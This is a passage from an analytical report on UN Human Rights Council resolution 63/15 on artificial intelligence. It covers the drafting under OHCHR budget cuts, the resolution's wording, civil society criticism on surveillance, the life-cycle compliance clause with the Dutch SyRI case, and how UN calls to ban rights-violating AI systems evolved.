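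It is uncertain whether the same thing happened in September 2026. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint statement by civil society organisations at the end of the session, regrets that the AI resolution does not deal sufficiently with surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. Many governments buy surveillance technology and would prefer not to see it singled out, so stronger passages may have been dropped during the consultations, or the core group may never have proposed any. Only a comparison of the first draft with the final text could settle this.

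Softer wording is sometimes worth accepting. If the sponsors had insisted on a firm paragraph about surveillance and won by 30 votes to 10, campaigners would have had better language to quote, but the ten governments that voted against it would have had a lasting excuse to ignore it. A text that no member voted against is more useful for questioning a reluctant government. The firmer, more precise text would have been more useful to a legislator drafting a law on facial recognition, even with ten votes against it.

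### Drafting during a cash crisis

OHCHR's budget also limited what the sponsors could ask for. Deputy High Commissioner Awa Dabo told the August meeting that the General Assembly had approved $221.19 million for OHCHR from the UN's regular budget for 2026, about 10 percent less than the $246.47 million approved for 2025. The office had received only about 80 percent of the 2026 amount, roughly $177 million, and in instalments. An office that does not know when the next instalment will come cannot easily hire someone for two years or sign a long contract. Dabo urged member states to pay their contributions in full and on time.

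The shortage affects even the Council's most urgent decisions. The Council set up a commission of inquiry on the eastern provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in February 2025, but the commission did not visit the country until July 2026. Hiring restrictions were a main reason for the delay. The body created in October 2025 to collect evidence on Afghanistan still had no staff in late August 2026. The Council's independent experts now make only about one country visit a year each. According to ISHR, cuts to reporting and resources affect about one in four of the experts' thematic mandates. The Advisory Committee, whose study of AI and good governance was due to be discussed by delegates in September, could not hold its August session.

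To save money, the Council must also hold at least 10 percent fewer meetings than in 2024, and at the 63rd session it limited speakers in general debates to 90 seconds each.

In August, sponsors therefore stressed how little their drafts would cost. Indonesia promised that its resolution on child nutrition would not request any activity that needed extra money. Australia said it would bring back its text on national human rights institutions only every three years. The EU called on everyone to help make the best use of OHCHR's resources. A new special rapporteur on AI would have been hard to defend in that setting, because the post would need money for staff and travel every year. The AI resolution requests a Council discussion and an OHCHR report, which are both one-off tasks.

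Bangladesh said it was not creating a new mechanism because it wanted to avoid duplication. It did not mention cost, so the influence of the budget is an inference. The overlap with the study that the Council requested in 2025 also shows that saving money was not the sponsors' only priority. But the shortage of money and the search for consensus both favoured a modest request. A government that disliked the idea of an AI expert could object to the expense without arguing about human rights.

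Dabo said that all the thematic reports at risk for the 63rd session were now expected, though several would be late and available only in unedited form. For two of them, OHCHR had saved money by holding smaller meetings online, often in a single language, which she said made it harder for a wide range of people to take part. The AI report is therefore more likely to be late and draw on a narrow set of contributors than not to appear at all. People who cannot follow a meeting in English would be the first to drop out, including many in the developing countries that the sponsors wanted to bring into the debate.

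## What the resolution says and what it leaves out

Resolution 63/15 warns of harm from AI and argues for spreading its benefits to poorer countries. The main source for the resolution's contents is Shany's article for the Institute for Ethics in AI, which goes through the text in order and quotes some of its phrases. The ATS dispatch published by La Télé paraphrases several other points, and civil society groups mention a few more.

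### The preamble

Paragraphs in the preamble of a UN resolution usually begin with a participle. In resolution 53/29 of 2023, for example, the Human Rights Council used "Recognizing", "Recognizing also" and "Recognizing further" to introduce points about digital divides, people with disabilities, and women and girls. Such paragraphs contain no requests or instructions, but diplomats still argue over them because lawyers use the preamble to interpret the rest of the resolution and the drafters of later resolutions often copy it.

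Shany divides the preamble of resolution 63/15 into three parts. The first lists the resolution's sources, which include the two Covenants, the Guiding Principles, the Global Digital Compact, earlier Council resolutions, UNESCO's work on AI ethics and the Scientific Panel's Preliminary Report, then three months old. The preamble also mentions the Global Dialogue of July 2026 and the work of OHCHR, the Council's Advisory Committee and its independent experts.

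These sources differ greatly in legal weight, from the binding Covenants to a scientific assessment. Citing them together shows a ministry or a court where to look for detail, but does not give them equal weight. All the sources Shany lists come from the UN system, and they do not include the Council of Europe's binding 2024 AI treaty.

The second part of the preamble deals with the effects of AI on human rights. Among the benefits are better health care, education, research, access to information and development. The list of harms is longer. Shany finds the following rights at risk, some of which the text names and others it only implies:

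- freedom from discrimination, including through profiling (sorting people by their characteristics or predicted behaviour)
- privacy
- freedom of opinion and expression, including access to information
- participation in public affairs
- freedom from violence and harm
- decent working conditions

A diplomat questioning another government can quote a right that the text names, but if the text only implies the right, that government can dispute the reading.

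Much of the Council's earlier work on AI, including the reports by Kaye, Khan and Bachelet, concerned privacy or free expression. The new resolution is broader because it includes working conditions. It also mentions the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, which neither Covenant contains. The Council recognised that right only in 2021, and the General Assembly did so in 2022. AI affects this right mainly through data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and often water for cooling, and through the mining of materials for computer chips. People who live near a data centre or a mine may be harmed by this without ever using the AI systems.

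The third part sets out principles. According to the text, "human dignity and human agency should remain central" to AI at every stage, including its governance. Agency here means people's ability to make their own choices. The preamble then lists more practical principles, including transparency, explainability, accountability, meaningful human oversight and effective remedies.

Suppose a city uses software to rank applicants for public housing, and one woman drops to the bottom of the list. Transparency requires the city to tell her that software ranked her. Explainability means that the city can also tell her why she ranked so low, for instance because the system counted a debt she has since repaid. Meaningful oversight requires an official with the time, information and authority to overrule the ranking. Someone who approves 300 rankings a day without opening a file does not provide that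 oversight. Accountability means that the city and its supplier cannot avoid responsibility for the mistake by blaming each other. An effective remedy would correct her record and restore her place in the queue.

The preamble also calls for human rights due diligence and human rights impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a law, project or system will affect people's rights. In the housing case, the city would carry out an assessment before buying the software and continue due diligence for as long as the software ran. Resolution 53/29 included both in an operative paragraph. Shany describes them as part of the new resolution's preamble, where they carry less weight unless the operative part repeats them.

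### The operative paragraphs and their verbs

Each of the 23 operative paragraphs begins with a present-tense verb whose subject is the Council. The UN has no binding ranking of these verbs, but delegates treat some as stronger than others and negotiate over which to use.

The Council uses "reaffirms" to restate a position that it or another UN body has already taken. According to Shany, the first operative paragraphs reaffirm that AI can both advance and harm human rights, and that international law applies to it. Reaffirming a point does not call for action, but it presents the point as settled.

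The Council "calls upon" states to consider AI's effects on human rights when they develop their own rules, and to take appropriate measures against the harm. The phrase is a request, weaker than "urges".

"Encourages" is weaker and suits action that the Council would welcome without expecting it from everyone. A likely example is the passage on digital public goods, which are open software, data, AI models and similar resources that anyone may use. According to the ATS dispatch, states, the UN and others "should" support such goods, especially to widen access to digital infrastructure, while states "must" fight discrimination. This difference suggests that the resolution uses a milder verb for digital public goods, but does not prove it, because the dispatch paraphrases the text in French.

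Resolutions normally use "decides" for the Council's own actions and "requests" for work by OHCHR. "Requests" is among the most effective verbs in a resolution because OHCHR has to respond if it has the money, while a call upon 193 governments may produce nothing.

When the Council asks for "appropriate measures", each government can decide what is appropriate, so the request may be weak even if the verb is firm.

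The three points that made the news, on international law, bans and legislation, seem to come early in the operative part, judging by the order of the summaries. A less prominent point is that, according to the ATS dispatch, a human must control any decision in which AI plays a part. Taken literally, this would cover every email that a spam filter blocks and every payment that a bank stops because its software flags possible fraud, which are too many for people to check one by one.

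The preamble's phrase "meaningful human oversight" covers more arrangements. A person could approve each decision in advance, review it after a complaint, or monitor the system as a whole and switch it off if it goes wrong. Advance approval may be the minimum for a decision to refuse someone asylum, while general monitoring is enough for a spam filter. The exact wording therefore matters to any authority that wants to follow the resolution, and a news summary is a poor guide to it.

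The dispatch also says that responsibility must be clear. This is difficult because one company may have trained the model, a second adapted it and a third sold it to the authority that uses it. The authority may be unable to trace an error to the model's training data, and the developer may never learn that an official gave the system the wrong task.

Shany adds that when governing AI, states should take account of different national contexts and capacities, promote other states' participation in regulation, and ensure access to information about AI systems. The reference to national contexts could help a small country whose regulator has five employees to start with the most dangerous uses instead of copying the laws of a much richer state. But a government with a large security service could cite the same words to defend weak limits on that service. The small country has the better argument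 under human rights law, since a lack of resources does not excuse unlawful surveillance.

### Provisions for developing countries

Much of the resolution concerns the gap between countries that build AI and countries that mostly import it or do without. According to the civil society statement that ISHR published, the text acknowledges that AI has spread unevenly within and among countries, and that its development and the resulting wealth are highly concentrated. Velez writes that the resolution insists on keeping technical capacity from concentrating among a few actors.

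Digital divides most directly affect the right to share in the benefits of science. A clinic without reliable electricity or internet access cannot use AI to read X-rays, however cheap the software is, and even one that has both may lack staff who can tell when the software is wrong. The resolution mentions divides within countries as well as between them, so it also applies to a rich state whose rural hospitals lag behind those in its capital.

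Language is another barrier. The preamble refers to "low-resources languages", which have little digital text or recorded speech for training AI models. Models usually perform worse in these languages. A health chatbot may give sound advice in English but mistranslate a dosage in Tharu, a language of southern Nepal. If a public health service relies on the chatbot, Tharu speakers get worse care because of their language, which raises a question of discrimination. People may also use their own language less when digital services work only in a larger one, and the preamble mentions the risk to cultural diversity.

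The preamble proposes support through capacity development, knowledge-sharing, technology transfer and access to open models. Capacity development includes training engineers, but a country also needs regulators, judges and journalists who understand AI well enough to question it. Without such people, a government could acquire powerful systems much faster than the means to control them.

Technology transfer is harder for states to arrange, because private companies own most of the leading technology. A government can't simply hand a company's model to another country, but it can pay for licences, publish research it has funded, or require its grant recipients to share their results.

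Open models avoid part of this problem because anyone can download and run them. A health ministry could install one on its own computers and adapt it to a local language without sending patients' records abroad. It would also depend less on a foreign supplier that might raise prices or end the service. But once a model is public, its developer cannot recall it or stop a police force from adapting it to track government critics. States that promote open models therefore need rules for the people and authorities that use AI as well as for its developers.

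The stated purpose of this support is developing countries' "full, equal and meaningful participation" in discussions and processes on AI. The ATS dispatch likewise says that all countries must be able to take part in discussions on regulation. Such participation does not include access to the technology. A country could take part in every negotiation and still have no data centre, or receive free software and have no say in the rules for it. The resolution addresses both participation and access, but participation costs less to provide.

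The Council has no development budget and cannot pay for computers or training, so poorer countries must look to donors, development banks or the fund for AI capacity that Guterres announced in July 2026. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights mentions international assistance and cooperation as a way to realise those rights, but governments have long disagreed over whether this obliges rich states to help poor ones. The resolution's recommendation to share technology is non-binding, so both sides can keep their positions, which may have made this part of the text easier to accept.

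### The follow-up it orders

The Council's discussion in June 2027 will come several months before the OHCHR report, so delegates will probably not have the report by then. OHCHR could draw on their comments when writing it. Geneva is also due to host the next global AI summit in June, and regulation will be one of its subjects, according to the ATS dispatch.

The dispatch mentions no new expert, working group or other standing body, which fits Bangladesh's promise in August to avoid parallel mechanisms. A discussion or a report would not give anyone the power to inspect an AI system. Arete News reported on the session's opening day that High Commissioner Türk had called for independent verification of AI companies' claims about their systems, which would go much further than the follow-up reported so far.

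According to the ATS dispatch, the resolution also calls for stronger international cooperation and more coherence among initiatives on AI. OHCHR could limit overlap between the new report and the legal study ordered in 2025. The study could explain the legal duties that apply to all digital technology, and the report could examine how those duties apply to particular uses of AI, such as welfare decisions or policing.

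### Criticism and the aim of balance

On 7 October, the day after the resolution passed, civil society organisations gave it a mixed review in a statement published by ISHR. They welcomed its recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights and can harm the environment, but asked the core group to go further on the environment in future. They also noted its acknowledgement that AI development and the wealth from it are concentrated.

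The same organisations wanted stronger language on how AI increases the dangers for historically marginalised groups. According to Shany, the preamble mentions people in vulnerable situations, especially children and victims of racism. But mentioning these groups doesn't explain how AI systems harm them. For example, software trained on past hiring decisions may reject applicants from a minority because employers used to reject people from that minority. Those rejections then become part of the data used to train later versions.

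The Council had firmer wording available in its resolution 53/29, where it recognised that digital divides "may reflect and amplify" existing inequalities and listed divides by age, disability, gender and place. It also said there that developers should consult people with disabilities when designing technologies for them. Delegates may have left some of this to other texts in 2026. According to the ATS dispatch, the Council also adopted, by consensus, a first resolution on the rights of women and girls in relation to digital technologies, which calls for preventing sexist violence that such technologies make easier. Readers looking for the Council's position on AI and women therefore need both resolutions.

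The organisations' most serious objection is that the text contains too little on surveillance and on freedom of assembly and association. They argue that AI designed for surveillance and control is already a threat. Shany's list of the rights at risk omits both assembly and association. A lawyer could use the resolution to challenge facial recognition at a demonstration as a loss of privacy, but it would be less useful for describing the harm to people who stay at home because they fear the cameras, or to a trade union whose members stop attending meetings.

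These people still have their rights under the Covenant on civil and political rights, even though the resolution does not mention them. But officials who use the resolution as a checklist when they buy an AI system may ask about privacy and discrimination and forget about protest. OHCHR may also give protest less space in its report if the Council did not ask it to cover the subject.

Shany, who wants international standards to go further, calls the resolution a welcome development that "falls short in several ways". *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025) discussed a much more ambitious text, an international bill of human rights for AI. His institute held a summit on AI and human rights the day before the Council acted, where several prominent speakers called for human rights to have a larger place in AI governance.

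The sponsors had a different aim, and Bangladesh's mission in Geneva described their approach as balanced, forward-looking and centred on human rights, with room for AI's potential in development and innovation as well as its effects on rights. The mission called the adoption an important milestone in a press release, which the news site bdnews24.com (2026) reported in Bengali. It named eight core group members: the six organisers of the September consultations, plus Greece and Guyana. If all eight co-sponsored the resolution, they account for the four regional groups in Shany's count, and no Eastern European state had co-sponsored it.

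The resolution largely meets its sponsors' own standard. It covers both the benefits and the harms of AI, and it treats lack of access to AI as a human rights problem alongside misuse. A text that dealt only with the dangers would have left out a major concern for countries where few people can use the technology.

But the civil society groups wanted a fuller account of the harms and did not object to the passages on benefits, so this balance does not address their criticism. The sponsors could have added a paragraph on surveillance at protests without cutting anything on health care or technology transfer.

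The likelier obstacle was political. Governments can often blame companies or richer countries for problems with labour, the environment and unequal access. But they surveil protesters themselves, so a firm paragraph about it would have applied directly to states whose consent the sponsors needed. The resolution does cover privacy, speech and elections, where governments also violate rights. A paragraph on protest, however, would have named a setting where the police are usually the ones using the technology.

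## Compliance with international law at every stage of an AI system's life

In one of the first operative paragraphs of resolution 63/15, the Council reaffirms that international law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI, according to Shany's summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI. The summary paraphrases the paragraph, but the original probably lists the same five terms, because a preamble sentence that Shany quotes has them in the same order.

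The ATS dispatch on La Télé shortens this to a demand that every stage comply with international law, "de la fabrication à l'utilisation" (from manufacture to use). That leaves out governance, the laws, inspections and standards around a system. Including governance means that governments must also respect international law when they regulate AI. For example, a law requiring every chatbot to report criticism of the president would violate free expression, even if the developers had done nothing wrong.

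The Council "reaffirms" an existing duty to comply with international law rather than creating a new one, so a government can't exempt its older AI systems by arguing that it bought them before October 2026.

Neither version identifies who has to comply, so the clause means little until someone works out which legal duties each ministry or company has at each stage of a system's life.

### Why the stages before and after use matter

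Suppose a company copies millions of photographs from social media without permission, trains a facial recognition system on them and sells it to the police, who use it with a judge's approval to find a kidnapped child. Nobody would have broken a rule that covered only the system's use, even though the company interfered with the privacy of everyone in the photographs before the police used it. The people who label training data may also work in exploitative conditions, which harms them before anyone uses the system.

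A rule that covers only the use of an AI system also puts the burden on the person who knows least about it. Engineers choose the data, the goal and the acceptable error rate before an official sees a risk score, and the official may be unable to find out what they chose. Harm may continue even after an authority stops using the system, because its data and scores may remain in other files.

A badly designed model that is never used may violate nobody's rights, provided that the developer obtained the data lawfully and treated the workers properly. International law therefore mainly requires states, during the design stage, to take care to prevent harm they can foresee.

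### How the wording developed

The Council and the General Assembly have described the life cycle differently over the years:

| Resolution | Stages it names | What should apply there |
|---|---|---|
| Council 47/23 (2021) | Conception, design, use, development and further deployment of digital technologies | Respect for human rights |
| Council 53/29 (2023) | The "lifecycle" of AI systems | Respect, protection and promotion of human rights |
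| Assembly 78/265 (2024) | Design, development, deployment and use of AI | Respect, protection and promotion of human rights |
| Council 63/15 (2026) | Design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI | International law |

The UN Human Rights Council listed the stages of an AI system's life in the preamble of a 2021 resolution, and in 2023 it moved the life cycle into an operative paragraph. The American-led text of 2024, as UN News reported it, lists four of the five terms that Shany found in resolution 63/15.

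The largest change in 2026 is the move from human rights to international law as a whole, which also includes the rules on war and on relations between states. The 2023 text, resolution 53/29, was more precise about data. It covered collection, use, sharing, archiving and deletion, while the five terms in the 2026 text mention neither data collection nor retirement. A lawyer could argue that development includes collection and that governance includes deletion, but the case would be easier to make with resolution 53/29, which names both.

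### Which law applies

Shany writes that the reference to international law "may include" human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the principles of the UN Charter. In a Security Council debate, Switzerland named the same three as the existing framework for AI, according to A Plus for Peace, a Swiss government site.

Human rights law is the most important of these bodies of law for ordinary uses of AI. It applies in peace and war, and mainly governs how a state treats people under its authority. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds the parties to a war. They must direct attacks only at fighters and military targets, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions to protect them. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.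 That ban would apply to a government that set an AI agent to destroy a neighbour's power station, even if the software had chosen the method.

Shany counts the principles on business and human rights as part of human rights law here, although the Guiding Principles are not binding.

### OHCHR's study of states' duties

Less than four months before the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, OHCHR published a detailed study of states' obligations across the AI life cycle. The study appeared on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The Council had requested it in resolution 59/11 and had asked about digital technologies in general, but OHCHR concentrated on AI, which increases the overlap with the report that resolution 63/15 requests.

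García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* explains that OHCHR treats due diligence as a duty of states that is much older than AI. This duty requires states to take reasonable care to prevent harm that they know about or ought to know about. Human rights lawyers usually discuss due diligence as something companies should do.

The study traces the duty to two disputes. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known of mines in its waters and had not warned the British warships that struck them. Neither ruling required proof that the government itself had released the fumes or laid the mines.

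Both disputes concerned harm to another state, whereas AI often harms people in the country that uses it. To cover such harm, OHCHR relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency. The opinion described an "enhanced" form of due diligence, with risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedies. OHCHR applies the same standard to AI. This is the most contestable step in its argument, because the opinion concerned climate change and came from a court for the Americas. A government elsewhere could accept a duty of ordinary care over AI but reject the enhanced one.

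According to García Salamanca, OHCHR holds that the features of AI raise the standard of care. AI systems are hard to explain, depend on huge amounts of personal data and pass through many companies in many countries. They also operate at such a large scale that even a small error rate harms many people. Researchers have documented biased results and automated errors for years, so a government can no longer claim that such harm was unexpected. García Salamanca concludes that the state in effect has to show that a system is safe, and those affected should not have to prove that it harmed them.

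That would be a major change in practice, but OHCHR cannot impose it. García Salamanca points out that the study does not explain how to enforce these duties against a government that is unwilling to meet them or lacks the skill to do so. The study ends by recommending that states use OHCHR's advisory services.

### What a state owes in each role

OHCHR's study covers states' duties when AI is "designed, developed, procured, sold, deployed or operated", according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Shany's five terms don't mention procurement or sale, which matter because a state's duty changes with its role.

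A state that develops its own AI system, for example in a tax authority's software department, must respect human rights from the first dataset onward. The engineers act for the state, so the state cannot shift responsibility for violations to a supplier.

When a state buys an AI system instead of developing one, it has the same duty to respect human rights but less control over the system. It has the most influence before signing the contract, when it can still demand access to test results or choose another supplier. According to OHCHR, many countries have general requirements for public authorities to assess the effects of their projects, but no binding human rights standards for buying AI from private companies. An authority can follow every purchasing rule and still buy a system that nobody outside the supplier is allowed to examine.

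A state has the most direct duty when it uses an AI system itself, because its officials make the decisions that affect people. It must be able to justify each arrest or refusal of a benefit.

The state, as regulator, has the duty to protect even at stages where no public authority takes part. According to CADE, OHCHR extends this duty to regulating developers, companies that deploy AI, data brokers (firms that trade in personal data) and infrastructure providers such as cloud companies. A government violates the duty when a company causes harm that the government could have foreseen and took no reasonable steps to prevent.

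These roles can conflict. A government that has spent heavily on a welfare system has a reason not to let its regulator find fault with the system. OHCHR therefore recommends independent oversight bodies and public registries of the AI systems that authorities use.

Countries that import all their AI have no developers to regulate. When the Council debated the UN Working Group's 2025 report on buying and deploying AI, the group's chair acknowledged that the report did not cover AI development, but said that human rights belonged in the whole life cycle. *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), by the Geneva human rights organisation GCHRAGD, records that the chair listed global cooperation on common definitions first among the options for states. An importing country can also make respect for human rights a condition of purchase, though a small market may have little bargaining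 power.

### What a company owes

Resolution 53/29 refers to states' "obligations" under human rights law and to businesses' "responsibilities" in line with the Guiding Principles. If the new clause follows the same distinction, a company that trains a biased model doesn't violate a Covenant, though it may break a national law on discrimination, data protection or employment.

Businesses have human rights responsibilities at every stage of an AI system's life. Members of the UN Working Group said in a statement published by ReliefWeb that businesses "cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities", even when they use another company's AI. A bank that rejects loan applicants using software it bought remains responsible for how it treats them. The supplier is also responsible for the software's design.

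National laws divide these duties differently, and a developer may have to disclose its training data in one country but not in another. The Guiding Principles apply in both countries.

### A welfare-fraud system, stage by stage

In 2020, a Dutch court ruled on SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), which the government had built to find people likely to be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Legislation let public bodies combine 17 categories of data about residents, including work, debts, housing, education and benefits. The software compared the combined records with a risk model and flagged people for possible investigation.

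Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and declared it not binding. The government did not appeal.

The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but found that SyRI did not fairly balance that aim against the intrusion into people's lives. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret. The law did not require it to tell people that the system had processed their data, so they could hardly defend themselves against a suspicion they didn't know about. The court could not verify the government's account of how the model worked, which weighed against the state. It also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer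 "problem" neighbourhoods, where it might link fraud with low income or a migrant background.

A SyRI flag did not stop anyone's benefits, but the court found that it still significantly affected private life. Nobody had to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person. The judges could therefore examine the data gathering, the model's design and the safeguards together, much as a life-cycle approach requires. However, their power to do this came from a regional treaty that Dutch courts can apply directly, and a resolution would not have given it to them.

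Suppose a benefits agency now buys a replacement from a private company. It scores 400,000 households, and inspectors visit those with the highest scores. If the system wrongly flags just one household in a hundred, 4,000 families come under suspicion. The agency and its supplier could divide the work as follows:

| Stage | Main right at stake | Who owes what | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
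| Data collection | Privacy | The agency and every office that supplies data must have a legal basis and take only what they need | The law behind each transfer, and a reason for each type of data |
| Design and training | Equality | The agency must choose a lawful goal; the supplier should test for bias | Error rates by group, and a record of the indicators rejected |
| Purchase | Privacy, equality and remedy | The agency must secure access to the system; the supplier should disclose its limits | Contract terms that let independent auditors examine the model |
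| Deployment and use | Social security and a fair procedure | The agency must tell people, give reasons and let an official overrule the score | Notices, reasons in case files, and the number of scores overruled |
| Monitoring | Equality and remedy | The agency must look for errors; a regulator must be able to intervene | Regular audits, complaints and their outcomes |
| Retirement | Privacy and remedy | The agency, the supplier and anyone who received scores must stop using them | Deletion logs, and letters and repayments to people wrongly penalised |

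The table gives the supplier's responsibilities under the Guiding Principles. National law or the contract could make them binding.

Mistakes are easiest to miss during training. If an agency used to inspect immigrants more often than others, it would have caught more fraud among them even if both groups cheated at the same rate. A model trained on those cases learns to send inspectors back to the same families. Removing nationality from the data doesn't solve this, because a postcode or first language may reveal much the same information. A test on randomly chosen households gives better evidence, because it shows how often the model is wrong about each group.

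When the agency retires the system, the right to privacy conflicts with the right to a remedy. Deleting the scores at once would protect privacy, but a mother who lost her rent allowance because of a false flag needs the record to prove the mistake. The agency could lock the records, keep them out of all new decisions and delete them once the deadline for appeals has passed. It should first write to everyone who was penalised, since few people will appeal against a score they have never seen.

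### Four hard cases

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no fixed use when its developer trains it, and may later summarise novels or assess asylum claims. The clause covers design and development, so it rules out the argument that international law applies only once a customer chooses a use. During training, the developer can check the data and the working conditions of the people who label it. The developer can also foresee broad types of use, because customers already use such models to judge job applicants and benefit claimants.

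No developer can foresee every use. It would be reasonable for the developer to test for well-known dangers and publish the results, and for the customer to test the particular use. The clause does not specify where the developer's testing ends and the customer's begins. The boundary is even less clear with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OHCHR warns that several agents acting together can make outcomes harder to explain. A developer who tested each agent separately might also miss a fault that appears only when they interact.

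Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine how the models behave. They cannot recall a model after release or stop others from removing its safeguards, so the best chance to prevent harm comes before release. A police force that adapts such a model for surveillance becomes a developer as well as a user, and the state cannot shift its duty to the company that published the original.

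It is unclear what the company owes after release. Under Resolution 53/29, which follows the Guiding Principles, businesses should address harm linked to their products "by their business relationships". A stranger who downloads a file has no contract with the developer and may never give a name. One could argue that there is therefore no business relationship, and no continuing responsibility for what the stranger does. But one could also argue that publishing the model may itself contribute to the harm if the company knew how people were likely to misuse it. The second argument is stronger where the company's own tests had shown the danger, but the life-cycle clause does not settle the question.

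When a developer in one country harms people in another, international law applies in both countries, but the two governments may have different duties. Suppose a Californian company sells software to a hospital in Nepal, after workers in Kenya have labelled its training data. Nepal must protect the patients, and Kenya must protect the workers. Whether the United States must also control what the company does abroad is disputed. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights refers to people within a state's territory "and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States reads this as covering only people who meet both conditions. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant also includes people abroad who are under a state's power or effective control, but a state would rarely have such control over patients just because one of its companies supplied their hospital's software.

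According to the official commentary on the Guiding Principles, human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids states to regulate their companies' activities abroad. In 2017 the committee that monitors the Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which the United States has not ratified, went further and said that states must take reasonable steps to prevent harm those companies cause abroad. OHCHR's reliance on the Trail Smelter case favours a duty for the country where the harm begins, but that case concerned smoke drifting over a border, which is not very similar to software that a foreign hospital chooses to buy. García Salamanca describes the result as "jurisdictional gaps", in which no state oversees the whole system and each can leave the problem to another.

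Military AI is subject to both the law of armed conflict and human rights law. The Council had already addressed the subject in *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), which six European and Latin American states proposed. OHCHR's study also includes military uses. If Shany is right that the new clause covers the law of armed conflict, a defence ministry can't treat its laboratories as exempt from that law.

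When states study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires them to check whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States and India are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. One review of a missile may remain valid for years, but an AI system that identifies targets can change with every software update. A system that distinguishes tanks from buses in open desert may also fail in a crowded city. The clause does not specify how large a change requires a new legal review.

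## The call to ban AI applications that fail to respect human rights

According to the ATS dispatch on La Télé, any AI application that fails to respect human rights "doit être bannie" (must be banned). Resolution 63/15 probably uses milder words. Since 2024, UN bodies have had a standard formula for such systems, calling on governments and others to "refrain from or cease the use" of them. A reporter summarising 23 paragraphs in a few lines could easily have shortened that to "ban".

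The Council had used the same wording three months earlier, in its July 2026 resolution on disinformation. According to Media Rights Agenda, the Council applied it to AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" and to those that pose "undue risks" to people's enjoyment of their rights. A draft on disinformation from the UN Human Rights Council (2026) cites General Assembly resolution 78/265, which also contains this wording. Diplomats seeking consensus tend to copy phrases that governments have already accepted, and Bangladesh had promised that its text would build on earlier work. The earlier wording is therefore the best guide to what the Council adopted in October, although the sponsors may have chosen a stronger verb.

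For example, if a hiring program rejected qualified women because of a flaw that its supplier could fix, the dispatch's wording would require a ban because the program fails to respect human rights. But the program could be operated lawfully, so the formula would cover it only if the risk were "undue". Even then, the employer could start using it again after the repair.

Following the formula also takes less government action than a ban would. A government can refrain from using a system by not buying it. To ban the system, its parliament would have to forbid companies and public authorities to use it and set a penalty. The formula mentions companies only as "other stakeholders", for whom it is advice. Because the formula concerns use, a firm could keep developing the system and selling it abroad without contradicting the formula, though national law might still prohibit this.

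### Three measures called a ban

Campaigners, officials and journalists use the word "ban" for three measures that work differently:

- A ban by type names an application and forbids it. If a law forbids employers to use emotion recognition, a manager only has to know whether a product infers emotions. But a supplier may try to escape the law by describing its product differently.
- A compliance ban covers any system that cannot operate lawfully, whatever its name. It also covers technology that nobody has invented yet, but somebody has to judge each system.
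- A moratorium suspends a use until the user or supplier meets certain conditions, such as passing an independent test for bias. It leaves open whether the use is acceptable in principle.

In her September 2021 report to the Council, Michelle Bachelet recommended that states "expressly ban" AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Her examples were social scoring by governments and systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds. For other high-risk systems, she proposed a moratorium on sale and use until adequate safeguards existed.

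She also wanted a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The moratorium would last at least until the authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and had no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination.

The UN formula is closest to a compliance ban, though it is only a request. It names no application, so nobody can cite it as a ban on facial recognition or social scoring as such. Its second half can work like a moratorium, since a government may resume using a system once the risk is no longer undue. Bachelet put the burden of proof on the authority that wanted to use facial recognition, but the formula does not specify who must prove whether a risk is undue.

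### How the wording developed

Governments did not accept Bachelet's advice at first. In the Council's 2023 resolution, they recognised that certain applications present an "unacceptable risk" but requested no action, although Global Partners Digital and others had wanted a ban on unlawful systems. ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023) was more favourable to the resolution. ECNL, which works on the law affecting civil society, had also contributed to the text.

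The UN General Assembly went further that December, when its resolution 78/213 included wording against AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Three months later, the Assembly adopted the full formula in resolution 78/265, the American-led text on AI and sustainable development. In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 urged states to use resolution 78/265 together with UN texts that focus more on human rights, including 78/213.

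OHCHR has since returned to a position closer to Bachelet's. In its June 2026 study of states' duties, it recommended that states refrain from using certain AI systems, or prohibit them, where they cannot effectively reduce serious risks, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

| Date | Text | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2021 | Bachelet's report | Ban systems that cannot comply; suspend other high-risk systems until safeguards exist |
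| July 2023 | Council resolution 53/29 | Some applications present an "unacceptable risk"; no action requested |
| Dec. 2023 | Assembly resolution 78/213 | Wording against applications that cannot comply |
| March 2024 | Assembly resolution 78/265 | Refrain from or cease using systems that cannot comply or that pose undue risks |
| July 2025 | Council resolution 59/11 | Repeats wording from 78/213 |
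| June 2026 | OHCHR study | Refrain from using, or prohibit, systems whose serious risks states cannot effectively reduce |
| July 2026 | Council resolution on disinformation | Same formula as 78/265 |
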